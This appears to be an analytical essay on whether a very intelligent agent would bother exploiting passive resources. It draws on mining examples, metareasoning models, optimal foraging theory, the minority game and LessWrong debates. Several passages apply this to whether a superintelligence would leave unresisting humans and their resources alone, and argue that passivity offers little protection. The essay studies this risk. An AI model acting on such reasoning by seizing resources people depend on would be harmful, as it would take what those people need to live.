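# The cost of intelligence and whether an agent would spend it on resources that do not fight back

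## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

The cost of intelligence is the energy, computation, materials and time that an agent, whether an animal, a person or a machine, uses to think. One view is that intelligence is worth this cost against an opponent that adapts, but is mostly wasted on things that do not, such as ore or sunlight. A very intelligent agent would then have little reason to outsmart a passive resource, and perhaps little reason to exploit people who do not resist it. The opposing view is that, once an agent has the ability, things that cannot respond take the least effort to exploit.

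Suppose two miners, Ruth and Tom, work the same sort of rock. Ruth works a copper seam alone, and the rock is her only obstacle. Tom has a rival on the next claim who watches where he digs and changes plans whenever Tom does.

Suppose Ruth can spend each day either studying her copper seam or digging. Her first day of study adds 40 tonnes to the season's output, the second adds 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5, while a day of digging brings up 8 tonnes. She should study for three days and then dig. Her study has diminishing returns, which means that each further unit of thinking adds less than the one before. Each day of study also has a running cost, which is the energy, computation or time that a further piece of thinking takes. Ruth stops studying on the fourth day because of the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other thing she could do with the day, in her case 8 tonnes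 of copper. Her training as a geologist is a fixed cost, incurred once however often she uses the ability, and she recovers none of it by not using what she learned.

Tom's first three days of study give him the same map. Then the rival sees where Tom's shaft is going and sinks another to reach the seam first. Tom's plan is now worth less, although the rock has not changed, and a fourth day of thinking, this time about the rival, may be worth more than any of the first three. Tom is in a contest, which means that each side's share of the prize depends on its effort compared with the other side's. If each miner's share is proportional to his effort, two miners who make equal efforts get half the copper each. If the rival then doubles his effort, Tom's share falls to a third, even though he knows as much as he did before.

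A passive resource is useful to an agent and does not change its behaviour to defeat the agent's plans. An antagonistic environment contains something that does adapt to defeat the agent, such as a rival, a predator or a defender. The same mine can contain both, and how much thought an agent gives a passive resource depends partly on who else wants it. Tom's rock is as passive as Ruth's, but Tom is racing a rival. A better way through the rock takes copper from the rival as well as from the ground, so an extra day spent on geology might be worthwhile for Tom when it would not be for Ruth.

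To outsmart something is to use modelling and planning to gain what force or a fixed routine could not have gained. In this sense, an agent can outsmart a rival by anticipating what the rival will do, and can outsmart a passive resource such as rock by working out how to extract it.

### Degrees of passivity

Ore is inert, but it still gets harder to mine, because the easy copper goes first and deeper shafts flood. This difficulty does not grow in response to Ruth's plans. The water does not rise because she bought a pump, and a pump that worked yesterday will keep working for the same depth of water.

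A plant with a toxin in its leaves is one step up from a resource with no defence. Its defence is fixed, so once someone learns to soak or cook the leaves, that solution keeps working. Over many generations selection may favour plants with a new poison, so plants that do not respond to a single eater can still adapt to its descendants. A fleeing fish responds within a second, but typically to a shadow or a disturbance in the water, and a fisher who knows which way fish bolt can put the net there. Fish that learn to avoid nets are harder to catch. An opponent who works out what the agent intends and moves before the agent acts is at the far end of the scale. The cases along this scale differ in how fast the response comes and how closely it depends on what the agent is planning.

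In Peter Watts's science fiction novel *Blindsight* (2006), a biologist contrasts two groups within one species, killer whales. Some eat fish, live in big groups and call to each other constantly. Others eat seals and sea lions, which take cover when they hear a tail slap or a train of clicks, so these whales hunt in small groups and keep quiet. The character says this to explain why the ship's vampire commander says so little in front of humans, and it is not evidence about real whales. In the story, the whales respond to alert prey with silence, which is not obviously the same as more thought. An adaptive target can call for stealth, speed, armour or numbers, and intelligence is only one of the traits that might help against it.

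People who do not resist are hard to classify. Unlike ore, they can start resisting later, and they may have allies who never agreed to stand aside. Whether they count as passive also depends on how much more capable the agent is than they are, because a plan that would defeat one agent may not hinder a much more capable one.

### The premises, and four conclusions people might draw

Set out in steps, the argument is this.

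1. Thinking is costly. It uses energy, computation and time that the agent could have put to another use.
2. A passive problem is soon solved well enough, and after that more thinking adds little.
3. An opponent that adapts keeps raising the amount of thinking required.
4. So only antagonism justifies the expense of high intelligence.

The last step goes further than the three claims above it justify. They imply that, other things equal, a further unit of thinking is likely to be worth more against an adaptive opponent than on a passive problem already half solved. Concluding "only" requires the additional claim that no passive problem is both hard enough and valuable enough to justify high intelligence by itself. That is a large claim about the world, and the definition of passivity does not support it, because a problem can be extremely hard even when nothing is trying to defeat the agent.

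An opponent may also raise the amount of thinking required without making that thinking worthwhile. Tom and his rival could keep matching each other's preparations until both had spent more than the copper was worth, and Tom would do better to sell the claim at some point before that.

Even someone who accepts all four steps has a choice about what to conclude, because at least four different things can pass for "the" conclusion:

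- (a) Passive surroundings will not produce high intelligence.
- (b) An agent that already has high intelligence will think little about passive things.
- (c) Such an agent will leave passive things alone.
- (d) Such an agent will leave unresisting humans alone.

Conclusion (a) is about the fixed cost of intelligence, and whether anything would build or grow a powerful mind with only rocks and weather to use it on. Conclusion (b) is about what an existing mind spends its running costs on. Either could be true without the other. For example, a species might evolve its brain through generations of contests with rivals and then use it on geology, since a fixed cost already paid does not affect the decision about what to think about next. In that case (a) would be true and (b) false.

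(c) does not follow from (b), because (b) is about thought and (c) is about conduct. For example, after three days Ruth has stopped thinking about the rock and is digging it up instead.

A little notation makes the failure exact. Let *V* be the value of a passive resource to the agent, *E* the energy and material that extraction uses up, *T* the cost of the thinking needed to extract it, and *O* what the same effort would earn in its best other use. The agent gains by taking the resource when

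*V* > *E* + *T* + *O*.

According to the argument, an agent thinks little about passive things because it soon solves such problems well enough. That makes *T* small, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy. So the reasoning behind (b), if it bears on (c) at all, counts against (c). Diminishing returns also count against (c), because the first units of thinking bring the largest gains. Ruth's first day, for example, brought 40 tonnes. An agent that thinks about a passive resource for only one day may already have most of what it needs to take all of it.

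A low *V*, a high *E* or a high *O* would support (c). Nobody mines the gold dissolved in seawater on a commercial scale because extracting it costs more than the gold is worth, even though seawater does nothing to prevent it. An agent might likewise leave a valuable resource alone if it had better prospects elsewhere. It might also fail to notice some resources if its attention is scarce, though this protects obscure, low-value resources better than valuable ones. These are real reasons to leave a resource alone, but they depend on the difficulty of extraction and the agent's alternatives, not on the resource's passivity.

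Conclusion (d) requires (c), or some substitute for it. It also assumes that people who do not resist count as passive, that they will continue to do so, and that the agent has no use for the land, energy and material they depend on. Whether these conditions would hold for a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, is a separate debate. If people are safe because they do not resist, then resisting would draw the agent's full attention, so the argument does not reassure anyone who might one day have something to object to.

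### Where the argument appears

No canonical paper seems to state the whole argument. Parts of it appear in a novel, two forum posts and some comments under posts, and none of these writers draws all four conclusions.

*Blindsight* states the claim about opponents most vividly. Its narrator recalls an old debate on Earth about extraterrestrials. Optimists held that any species able to cross space must have outgrown violence, Pessimists that the universe was probably empty, and Historians that anyone out there would be mean. The Historians reason from what tools are for. People with a comfortable climate and plenty to eat have no cause to invent fusion reactors, and people without enemies do not build fortresses. Storms and other natural disasters stop mattering once a people that survives them has conquered or adapted to them. The threats that keep mattering are those that "fought back, that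 countered new strategies with newer ones". The Historians conclude that a species with starships has spent its history struggling against intelligent enemies.

Watts thus claims that passive problems are soon solved and that adaptive opponents keep raising the stakes. He also offers a moderate version of conclusion (a), with technology in place of intelligence. On the Historians' account, harsh but passive surroundings can push a people to develop some technology, but only opponents push them past the plateau where they would otherwise rest. Watts doesn't account for the cost of thought and only suggests that contented people stop bothering.

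The passage also differs from the argument about resources because its passive things are *threats*. Once people have a roof that keeps out the storm, they want nothing more from the storm. But a resource that is "soon solved" is soon available, so understanding a copper seam is the beginning of wanting to empty it. The Historians also expect the starfarers to be belligerent, a trait carried over from the struggle that produced the starships, which is close to the reverse of (d). The hopeful view in the novel belongs to another character, who points out that the aliens do not even live in sunlight and so have no territory or resources to dispute with humans. In the notation above, she assumes a low *V*, because the aliens have no use for what humans have.

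The argument about the cost of intelligence comes from Alexander Kruel's (2011) *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running debate about AI risk. Kruel argues against the idea that an AI could improve its own intelligence, use the gain to improve itself again, and so pull far ahead of humans. He wrote on the forum as XiXiDu, and Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, later collected the interviews about AI risk that he published from 2011 to 2013. Kruel compares intelligence to a searchlight. Each increase makes the beam reach further, but the next useful discovery may also be further away, and an intelligence explosion requires the reach to grow faster than the distance. He writes that if the gain from more intelligence is far too small to justify the computation it requires and the time needed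 to find it, a perfectly rational agent might do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it has, or to acquire something else, such as more efficient sensors.

This states premise 1, that thinking is costly, and includes opportunity cost. The statement is conditional, and Kruel admits that the condition is uncertain: "We simply don't know if intelligence is instrumental or quickly hits diminishing returns." He does not distinguish passive problems from opponents, so his doubt applies to both. If he is right, facing an adaptive rival does not justify more intelligence either. He comes near conclusion (c) when he predicts that most AI systems with simple goals would not try to take over the universe to pursue them faster, even if nobody had told them where to stop. His reason is that an AI has no drive to expand quickly unless its design includes one. He adds that competent designers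 would be likely to set limits of time, space and energy anyway. Neither point depends on whether the resources within the AI's reach can resist.

Kruel's follow-up of March 2012, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, comes closest to saying directly that easy problems are soon solved well enough. He imagines a company such as Apple building a machine to answer any question. Asked for 1+1, the machine would not search the foundations of arithmetic for a hidden contradiction, because other customers are waiting. A sensible design would settle for answers very probably within two or three per cent of the best possible and move on. Another thought experiment in the post is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is most useful against opponents. Kruel imagines sending a hundred leading scientists and strategists, each with a machine gun, back to fight the Roman Empire. He suggests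 that the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition. In this example, superior knowledge is insufficient because the enemy adapts.

Comments on the 2011 post include both further support for the argument and the best reply to it. One commenter noted that only a few tens of species have developed intelligence and inferred that it is costly in general. The commenter added that even when more intelligence would help an AI reach its goals, acquiring it may not be worth the effort. When pressed, the commenter conceded that the evidence was weak, and others objected that evolution does not aim at intelligence. The observation is also hard to use here because nearly every animal lives among predators, parasites or competitors. If high intelligence is still rare, antagonism is at most one of its causes, and rarity alone cannot show that passive surroundings hold intelligence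 back.

The reply concerns scale. A commenter on Kruel's post imagined an algorithm that needs a one-kilowatt computer cluster and improves efficiency by 5 per cent. Using it would be absurd for a Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner that runs on a few watts, but well worthwhile for a power station. The algorithm saves more power than it uses when it controls more than 20 kilowatts, since 5 per cent of 20 kilowatts is one kilowatt. At a station producing 500 megawatts it would save 25 megawatts, or 25,000 times what it uses. The example involves no rival, and the turbines are as passive as Ruth's rock. The improvement is small, but the computation is still worthwhile because the station produces so much power. This seriously weakens the word "only" in step 4. It doesn't address diminishing returns, since finding a second 5 per cent might take a hundred times as much computation.

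Another reader raised computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem demands as it grows. Laying out a circuit board, for instance, involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of points, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a practical amount of time. The reader took this as a reason to expect diminishing returns in designing better hardware, but allowed that the cases engineers meet may be easier than the worst ones. A circuit board is about as passive as a problem can be, yet the search for a perfect layout can take up any amount of thought. The claim that passive problems are soon solved therefore depends heavily on "solved" meaning "solved well enough", and how good is good enough depends on what the last few per cent are worth to whoever is solving the problem.

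A later comment on LessWrong comes closest to applying all this to a resource. It appears in a discussion of whether a superintelligence would want the atoms in human bodies when there are so many others. The commenter defines an agent's reward as resources gained minus resources spent, including computation. It follows that one would not want to make a copper-mining robot too smart. The commenter adds that in a simple game, the return on further intelligence falls to zero once the player can solve the game, while in richer settings it shrinks but does not quite reach zero. For example, a cleverer primate finds a shorter path to apples, but no amount of cleverness helps a paralysed primate that has never seen the forest find one. The comment therefore contains premise 1, premise 2 and something very like conclusion (b), all applied to a passive resource. It does not support (c), because the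 robot of modest intelligence still mines the copper.

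## Formal models of when thinking pays

Ruth stops studying her copper seam once another day of study would bring in less than a day of digging. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this kind of judgement a general form. They defined the *value of a computation*, or piece of thinking, as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of the computation. An agent should keep thinking while some available computation has a positive value, and otherwise it should act. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the exact definition, in which both the improvement and the cost take into account any worthwhile thinking that comes afterwards, because a step may be useful only by making a later step possible.

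Suppose Ruth has to choose between two shafts. The north shaft will certainly yield 50 tonnes. The east shaft will yield either 20 or 70 tonnes, and she thinks these equally likely, so its average yield is 45. Without further thought, she digs north and gets 50. A one-day survey would tell her which yield the east shaft has. Half the time she would find 70 tonnes there and switch, and half the time she would stay with her 50, for an average of 60. The survey gains her 10 tonnes on average and she loses 8 tonnes of digging while she does it, so she should do it. If the better possibility in the east were 60 tonnes, the survey would gain only 5 and she should start digging. If it were 48, the survey would gain nothing, however much she learned about the rock, because no result could change where she digs.

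The value of thinking thus depends on what the agent would have done anyway. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) proposed a similar measure in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, where the value of an agent's position also depends on its best default action and on the stakes. An agent with a good routine gains little from thinking even if the stakes are high.

This rule makes no distinction between inert resources and rivals. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to I. J. Good, who suggested it in 1968 for deciding which lines of play a chess program should search. Russell and Wefald applied their version to the board game Othello, and Hay and colleagues tried theirs on Go. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied the rule to language models. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses it for AI agents that operate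 a computer through its screen, where the options to weigh include calling a tool or checking an outcome as well as reasoning.

Hay and colleagues also proved that an agent following the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain by knowing everything relevant before it chose, which for Ruth's two shafts is 10 tonnes. The limit rises when the stakes are higher or each computation costs less. It can be very high even though nothing in these problems is trying to defeat the agent.

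The limit applies only to the average. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. It runs simulations to learn about the uncertain option. If a simulated success follows a simulated failure, the agent's beliefs return to where they began, so if another simulation was worth running before, it is worth running again. The evidence can keep cancelling out for any length of time, although long runs are very unlikely. Even without an opponent, an agent that thinks correctly at every step can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

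Working out the value of a computation takes computation, so real agents use shortcuts. The most common is to estimate whether one more step of thinking would be worthwhile and stop if it would not. Hay and colleagues showed that whenever an agent using this shortcut would keep thinking, the best policy would too, but that the shortcut tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes several steps of thinking. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports the same weakness, but also that looking further ahead gave worse results in its experiments, since each prediction about future thinking rested on other rough predictions. Looking only one step ahead can therefore lead an agent to neglect passive problems. If a mineral seam yields nothing until someone understands it thoroughly, such an agent may never start studying it.

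### The same prize with and without a rival

The following figures are an invented illustration and come from no study. An agent wants a passive resource worth *V* = 1,000. With *c* units of thinking it captures a share 1 − exp(−*c*/*s*), where *s* measures how hard the problem is. At *s* = 10, the first 10 units of thinking capture 63 per cent of the resource, the next 10 capture 63 per cent of what is left, and so on. Each unit has a running cost of *k* = 1. The agent's net gain is

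*V*(1 − exp(−*c*/*s*)) − *kc*.

The agent should stop when one more unit adds only as much value as it uses up. This happens at *c* = *s* ln(*V*/(*ks*)), which here is about 46 units. By then the agent has 99 per cent of the resource, and its net gain is about 944.

In a contest like Tom's for the same prize, an agent spending *x* against a rival spending *y* gets a share *x*/(*x* + *y*). If both sides have the same costs and each responds as well as it can to the other, each spends *V*/(4*k*), or 250 units, and takes half the prize, for a net gain of 250. If the rival is weak and always spends 10 units, the agent does best by spending 90, which wins 90 per cent of the prize and nets 810.

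| Situation, with a prize of 1,000 and a running cost of 1 | Best amount of thinking | Share won | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy passive resource (*s* = 10) | 46 | 99% | 944 |
| Hard passive resource (*s* = 100) | 230 | 90% | 670 |
| Rival fixed at 10 units | 90 | 90% | 810 |
| Equal rival who also adjusts | 250 | 50% | 250 |
| Rival fixed at 640 units | 160 | 20% | 40 |
| Rival fixed at 1,000 units | 0 | 0% | 0 |

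The agent thinks less about the easy passive resource than about either the weak rival or the equal one, and it gains more from the resource than from either rival. Of the four conclusions, (b) is true here because the agent thinks little about the resource, and (c) is false because the agent takes nearly all of it.

The rows for stronger rivals show when Tom would do better to sell his claim. The agent's best amount of thinking rises as the rival becomes stronger, until the two are equal, and then falls. If the rival is committed to 1,000 units, the agent does best to stay out.

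An agent with rivals and limited thinking can still do best by using some of it on a passive resource, though a supporter of the argument might deny this. Suppose the agent has only 20 units of thinking to divide between the easy resource and the weak rival. It does best to use about 12 on the resource and 8 on the rival, since at that point one more unit would add the same in either place. It still captures about 70 per cent of the resource. Scarcity reduces the thinking that goes to the resource, but the agent gives up the most productive thinking about it last.

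#### Adding the cost of the ability

We have so far assumed that the agent already knows how to think. Suppose instead that it must first spend a fixed 1,000 to build the ability. The easy resource nets 944 and the equal contest nets 250, so neither alone justifies building it. Together they net 1,194, so an agent that expects to face both should build the ability, after which both prizes are worth taking.

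This is how conclusion (a) could be true while (c) is false. Passive surroundings alone would not have produced this agent, yet the passive resource supplies most of what it gains. The result depends on the figures. A passive prize of about 1,060 would cover the fixed cost alone, while an equal contest would need a prize of 4,000. An equal rival's thinking cancels much of what the agent's thinking wins, so such contests are a rather poor way to recover the fixed cost.

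The strongest case for (a) is one in which an agent can get most of a resource without thinking. A fixed routine can capture many passive resources, as a cow does when it grazes. The example leaves this case out because it assumes that an agent that does not think gets nothing. If a routine already captures 950 of the 1,000, thinking can add at most 50, and in the example it would net about 24, which is too little to justify building a costly mind. But these resources do not support (c), because the routine takes them anyway.

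#### When the agent leaves a resource alone

A resource worth 8 gives a different result. The first unit of thinking about a passive resource adds roughly *V*/*s*, so it is worthwhile only when *V* is greater than *ks*, which is 10. The agent correctly leaves this resource alone even though the resource cannot resist, so the argument about the cost of intelligence holds in this case.

It works only at the current cost of thinking. If *k* falls to 0.1, then *ks* is 1, and the agent spends about 21 units on the same resource, captures seven-eighths of it and nets about 4.9. The quantity *ks* is also the value that the agent leaves behind when it does take a passive resource, which is 10 out of 1,000 in the example and 1 out of 1,000 once thinking costs a tenth as much. In this model, high running costs protect only small resources and the last small part of large ones, and both shrink as the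 cost of thinking falls.

If extracting a resource costs more than the resource is worth, as with gold in seawater, cheaper thinking does not make extraction worthwhile unless it leads to a cheaper method.

If *k* falls from 1 to 0.1 for both sides in an equal contest, each does ten times as much thinking, spends the same 250 and nets the same 250 as before. The agent's net gain from the easy passive resource rises from 944 to about 992, so a general fall in the cost of thinking makes passive resources more attractive compared with evenly matched contests. The agent does better in the contest only if its costs fall relative to its rival's. If its thinking costs 0.1 a unit and the rival's still costs 1, it wins about 91 per cent of the prize and nets about 826.

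#### Which results depend on the curves

The numbers and some of the comparisons depend on the two formulas. An agent can think more about a hard passive problem than about a weak opponent, as in the table (230 units against 90). When *s* is between about 116 and 700, the agent thinks more about the passive problem than even about the equal contest. When *s* is above about 382, it also gains less from the passive problem than from the contest. Agents therefore think less about passive problems and gain more from them when those problems are fairly easy, but not in general.

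The contest formula, like the other one, is a modelling choice. When shares are proportional to effort, doubling one's effort against a rival whose effort stays fixed less than doubles one's share. In a more decisive contest, where a small advantage wins most of the prize, each side spends more. If shares are proportional to the square of effort, equal rivals spend 500 each and net nothing, which gives the agent a strong reason to look for a prize that nobody is defending.

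The passive curve leaves out thresholds. It assumes that the first unit of thinking is the most productive, but a cipher, for example, may yield nothing until someone breaks it. With a threshold, an agent does either enough thinking to cross it or none, so some valuable passive resources would stay untouched for a long time and then be taken all at once.

Two results hold whatever the shape of the curve. If thinking takes fewer resources, the agent's best net gain from a passive resource cannot fall, because the agent could keep its old plan and use less to carry it out. And if a rival only takes part of what the agent would otherwise have had, its presence cannot raise the agent's best net gain from the same prize. The rival can lead the agent to think more, which is the effect described in the argument, but whether the agent would pursue the resource depends on the net gain.

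### Spreading one thought over more

The reply about the robot vacuum cleaner and the power station, in a comment under *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, was that a small improvement justifies a fixed amount of computing if it applies to enough power. In the worked example, this corresponds to a larger *V*. If the easy passive resource is worth 10,000 instead of 1,000, the best amount of thinking rises only from 46 units to 69, so it falls from 4.6 per cent of the prize to 0.7 per cent. The amount grows this slowly because thinking has diminishing returns. In an equal contest, by contrast, each side's spending stays at a quarter of the prize however large the prize becomes.

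A large *V* can come from many small resources. Suppose there are a hundred deposits worth 8 each, so alike that one method works for all of them. Each alone is worth less than the thinking it would take. Together they are worth 800, and the agent spends about 44 units on thinking, once, and nets about 746. Passivity matters a great deal here, because a method that works on one deposit will work on the next. An agent often cannot reuse what it learns about opponents. Tom's rival, who watches where Tom digs, would have changed plans by the second deposit. The thinking needed per item therefore falls towards nothing for passive things that come in large numbers, but not for a resource that is both rare and unlike anything else.

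The same commenter added that intelligence also becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper, which is a claim about *k*. The commenter's lower bound on what is possible is a team of clever people running a thousand times faster than normal on less than a watt. That is a conjecture about the physical limits of computing, and measured prices of machine thinking are a better guide to the current value of *k*.

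### Choosing what to take

In the worked example the agent takes every prize that is worth the thinking it requires. A foraging animal often cannot do this, because it cannot look for other food while it is eating. Biologists study the resulting choices with the optimal diet model. *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* (Green, 1989) lists the model's assumptions. The forager cannot search for food and handle it at the same time. It meets items of each type one by one and at random, recognises them instantly and without effort, and already knows how common and how rewarding each type is. The most important assumption here is that the food is passive, meaning that the energy in an item, the time it takes to handle and the rate at which the forager meets it stay the same whatever the forager chooses.

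The forager tries to maximize the energy it gains per unit of time over the long run. It should take an item only if the item's energy divided by its handling time is higher than the average rate the forager could get without it. Suppose a hunter meets a hare once in every 50 minutes of searching, and a hare yields 100 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to catch and prepare. The hunter gets 100 units every 60 minutes, or 1.67 a minute. Hard nuts are also available, but they yield 12 units and take 10 minutes to open, which is only 1.2 a minute. The hunter should skip the nuts, even though they cannot run away, because opening them takes time that could be spent looking for hares.

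Then the hunter learns to open the nuts with a stone in 5 minutes. They now yield 2.4 a minute, so the hunter should take every one. The nuts became worth taking once the handling time fell below 7.2 minutes, although the nuts themselves had not changed.

Greater skill can also lead the hunter to leave the nuts alone. If the hunter instead learns to find hares twice as often, the rate from hares alone rises to about 2.86 a minute, and even nuts that take 5 minutes are not worth stopping for. This is probably the strongest formal support for the idea that a very capable agent would leave some things alone. But the hunter skips the nuts because of the opportunity cost, so they are safe only while richer things remain plentiful and the hunter cannot do both. A mining company with a good seam and a poor one can hire another crew, and it will work both seams if the poor one covers that crew's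 wages.

In this model, when valuable prey get better at defending themselves, the forager turns to poorer foods that do not. Suppose the hares become warier and each now takes 40 minutes to catch and prepare. The rate from hares falls to 1.11 a minute, and the nuts are worth taking even without the stone.

Green notes a further prediction, which people may find odd, that whether the forager takes an item depends on how common the better items are and not on how common the item itself is. A hunter who has enough hares would ignore nuts even if they covered the forest floor. The forager should also either always take items of a given type or never take them.

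Experiments and field studies support the model fairly well, but less well when the prey can move. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour of the Shore Crab Carcinus maenas* describes a classic test by Elner and Hughes, who gave shore crabs mussels of different sizes. With an unlimited supply, the crabs chose sizes close to the predicted best. As the best mussels ran out, they took less and less valuable ones, both larger and smaller than the best size. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* reports a finding by Sih and Christensen that the model is worse at predicting the diets of predators that attack mobile prey. They suggest this is because researchers often leave out the time a predator spends in pursuit, and because what a predator eats when prey can move depends more on which prey are vulnerable than on which it would choose.

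*Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer*, a study of wasps that hunt cicadas, uses this difference. It treats cicadas as effectively immobile prey, and so predicts that the theory will fit, because cicadas mostly hide instead of fleeing and a wasp can easily outfly one that takes off. This suggests that value and handling time determine whether a forager takes something that cannot escape, but only partly determine whether it takes prey that can. None of this is evidence about intelligence as such.

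Hill, Kaplan and colleagues (1987), in *Foraging Decisions Among Ache Hunter-Gatherers*, summarise five years of research in eastern Paraguay and conclude that energy return is probably the best single predictor of what the Ache pursue. Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1985), in *How Much Is Enough?*, tested the rival idea that hunter-gatherers need little and so limit what they take. If that were right, people might leave even a defenceless resource alone because they already had enough. Data from the Ache and other groups mostly contradicted this idea and mostly fit the foraging model. In the *Journal of Archaeological Method and Theory*, Eugène Morin and colleagues calculated energy yields and processing costs for more than 300 species of game. They found that an animal's size was a poor predictor of the return a hunter would get from it. The animal's behaviour, the method of hunting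 and the hunter's technology were better predictors. As with the stone in the nut example, a new tool can bring a species into the diet without any change in the species.

#### When to leave, and what learning is worth

Food often comes in patches, and a forager must decide when to move on. The standard answer, which Green attributes to the biologist Eric Charnov, is to leave when the rate of gain in the patch falls to the best average rate available elsewhere. Ruth followed the same rule when she stopped studying. The forager leaves some food uneaten in each patch, but less when the surroundings are poor or the next patch is far away.

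Green then calculates how much intelligence adds to a forager's catch in passive surroundings. The prey sit in patches that look alike but hold very different amounts, and there are two sizes of patch. A forager that ignores what it finds while searching a patch catches 4.60 prey per unit of time. One that adjusts its plans to what it finds catches 7.98 if it uses the same rule for both sizes, and 8.07 if it has a separate rule for each. The separate rules add only about 1 per cent, as we would expect from premise 2, but adjusting to what it finds raises the catch by about three-quarters, even though the prey do nothing to resist. Green leaves out the time and energy that the forager's calculations would take, so the example cannot show whether the larger catch would make up for them.

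### A forager that pays for its senses

Bhat and Redner (2022), in *How Smart Should a Forager Be?*, include the cost of intelligence in their model. Their forager lives among scattered morsels of food that don't move or grow back. Its intelligence is the distance *R* at which it can detect food. The forager heads straight for the nearest morsel if it is within *R*, and otherwise wanders at random. Each morsel fills the forager up completely, however recently it last ate, and the forager dies if it runs out of energy.

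Without intelligence, the forager uses energy at a basic rate *B*. Detection adds an amount proportional to its range *R*, so the full rate is *B* + *αR*. The forager uses this extra energy on every step, whether or not any food is within range, so it resembles the energy needed to maintain a brain more than the energy used by a particular thought. This matters to conclusion (a) because selection can favor shrinking an ability that constantly uses energy but seldom brings any benefit.

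Bhat and Redner found that the forager lives longest with an intermediate level of intelligence. A very small detection range *R* is slightly worse than none, because it shortens the time the forager can go without food and rarely helps it find food sooner. After that, a longer range prolongs life until *R* equals the distance the forager could travel on a full stomach. Beyond that distance, the forager would starve before reaching the food it detects, so the extra range only brings starvation closer. Simulations in one, two and three dimensions showed the same pattern.

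Bhat and Redner's figures for a one-kilogram forager show how the optimum arises. The forager stores 2.5 megajoules, uses 0.9 a day before adding the energy used by intelligence, and moves 0.6 kilometres a day. With no detection range, it could travel about 1.7 kilometres before starving. If each kilometre of range uses a further 0.1 megajoules a day, the range and the distance it can travel before starving are equal at about 1.4 kilometres. If each kilometre of range uses five times as much energy, they are equal at about 1.05 kilometres, which agrees with Bhat and Redner's remark that the best range depends only weakly on this energy use.

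The model counts against the strong form of (a), since some intelligence is useful here even without an opponent. It also supports the idea that passive surroundings limit how much intelligence is useful, though that limit comes from the forager's body rather than from the food becoming an easy problem. Doubling the animal's energy store raises the best range from 1.4 to about 2.6 kilometres. An agent with larger reserves can therefore use more intelligence in the same landscape, which is another form of the scale reply.

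In Bhat and Redner's model, "intelligence" is only the range at which a forager can detect food. The forager does not plan, remember, learn or outsmart anything. They say that the model has limited realism, and they name some of what it leaves out, such as the fact that running towards food takes more energy than wandering.

*The Advantage of Foraging Myopically* (2018) describes a related model in which every meal also restores a full stomach. A forager that often fails to eat food it comes across lives much longer in this model than one that eats everything it meets. The forager that always eats wastes food, because it often consumes a whole morsel when it is nearly full. The forgetful one tends to eat when it is hungry, so more food remains for later. A forager able to judge its own hunger could presumably do better than either.

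### When the others can think too

The foragers in these models are alone. Wakeling and Bak (2001), in *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, studied the opposite case, in which an agent's surroundings consist entirely of other agents. They used the minority game, in which every player chooses one of two groups on each turn and those in the smaller group win. Each of the 251 players was controlled by a small neural network whose inputs showed which group had won on a certain number of past turns, and this number is the player's memory. When a choice failed, the network weakened the connections that had produced it.

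In one run, 250 players had a memory of two turns and one had a memory of three. The player with the longer memory chose correctly about 99.8 per cent of the time, because the others crowded together. Suppose a third of the players won the last time a particular sequence of results came up. When it comes up again, they repeat their choice. The other two-thirds pick at random, so half of them join the earlier winners and half stay where they were. Two-thirds of the players are now on one side, and the remaining third wins. Players tossing coins would have split almost evenly. Learning from the same record made these players predictable, so one player with slightly more information could take advantage of nearly all of them.

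More memory did not always help. A single player with a memory of eight, among 250 with a memory of four, did no better than a coin toss. There are 256 possible sequences of eight results, and the player's network had only 48 neurons in the layer that had to tell them apart. When Wakeling and Bak set a player with a memory of five against the same crowd and enlarged that layer, the player's success depended on the number of neurons as well as on its memory. When they spread memories of one to eight evenly through the population, players with longer memories did better than those with shorter ones, but none won even half the time, as they would have by tossing coins. Wakeling and Bak deducted nothing from players' scores for memory, and any deduction would have lowered those scores further.

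The value of extra memory therefore depends on how much everyone else has. An agent that remembers one more turn than a uniform crowd has a large advantage, but loses it if the whole crowd gains the same extra turn. The same happens in the equal contest, where each side's thinking cancels the other's. This evidence is awkward for the argument about costs because these players do adapt, yet intelligence helped most against those that adapted slowly and uniformly. Wakeling and Bak conclude that an agent does really well only if it has "plenty of 'prey' whose weaknesses it can exploit", and that its chances are much worse if the prey are unpredictable or able to bite back.

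The size of the effect may be specific to their players. Wakeling and Bak note that in earlier work by Metzler, Kinzel and Kanter, players with a different kind of neural network ended up winning half the time on average and did not crowd together. Wakeling and Bak doubt that a superior player could have won by as much in that setting. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna reports from extensive simulations that the distinctive features of the original game do not depend on the players' memory. The players in that version choose among fixed strategies and do not learn new ones, so this result may not conflict with Wakeling and Bak's.

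## Comparisons between species

Conclusion (a) is that passive surroundings will not produce high intelligence. Most of the evidence comes from animals, because their brains use food that could otherwise go toward growth or offspring. A lineage should keep a large brain only if the brain brings in more than it uses. Biologists disagree about whether large brains evolved because they helped animals outdo rivals or because they helped them find food.

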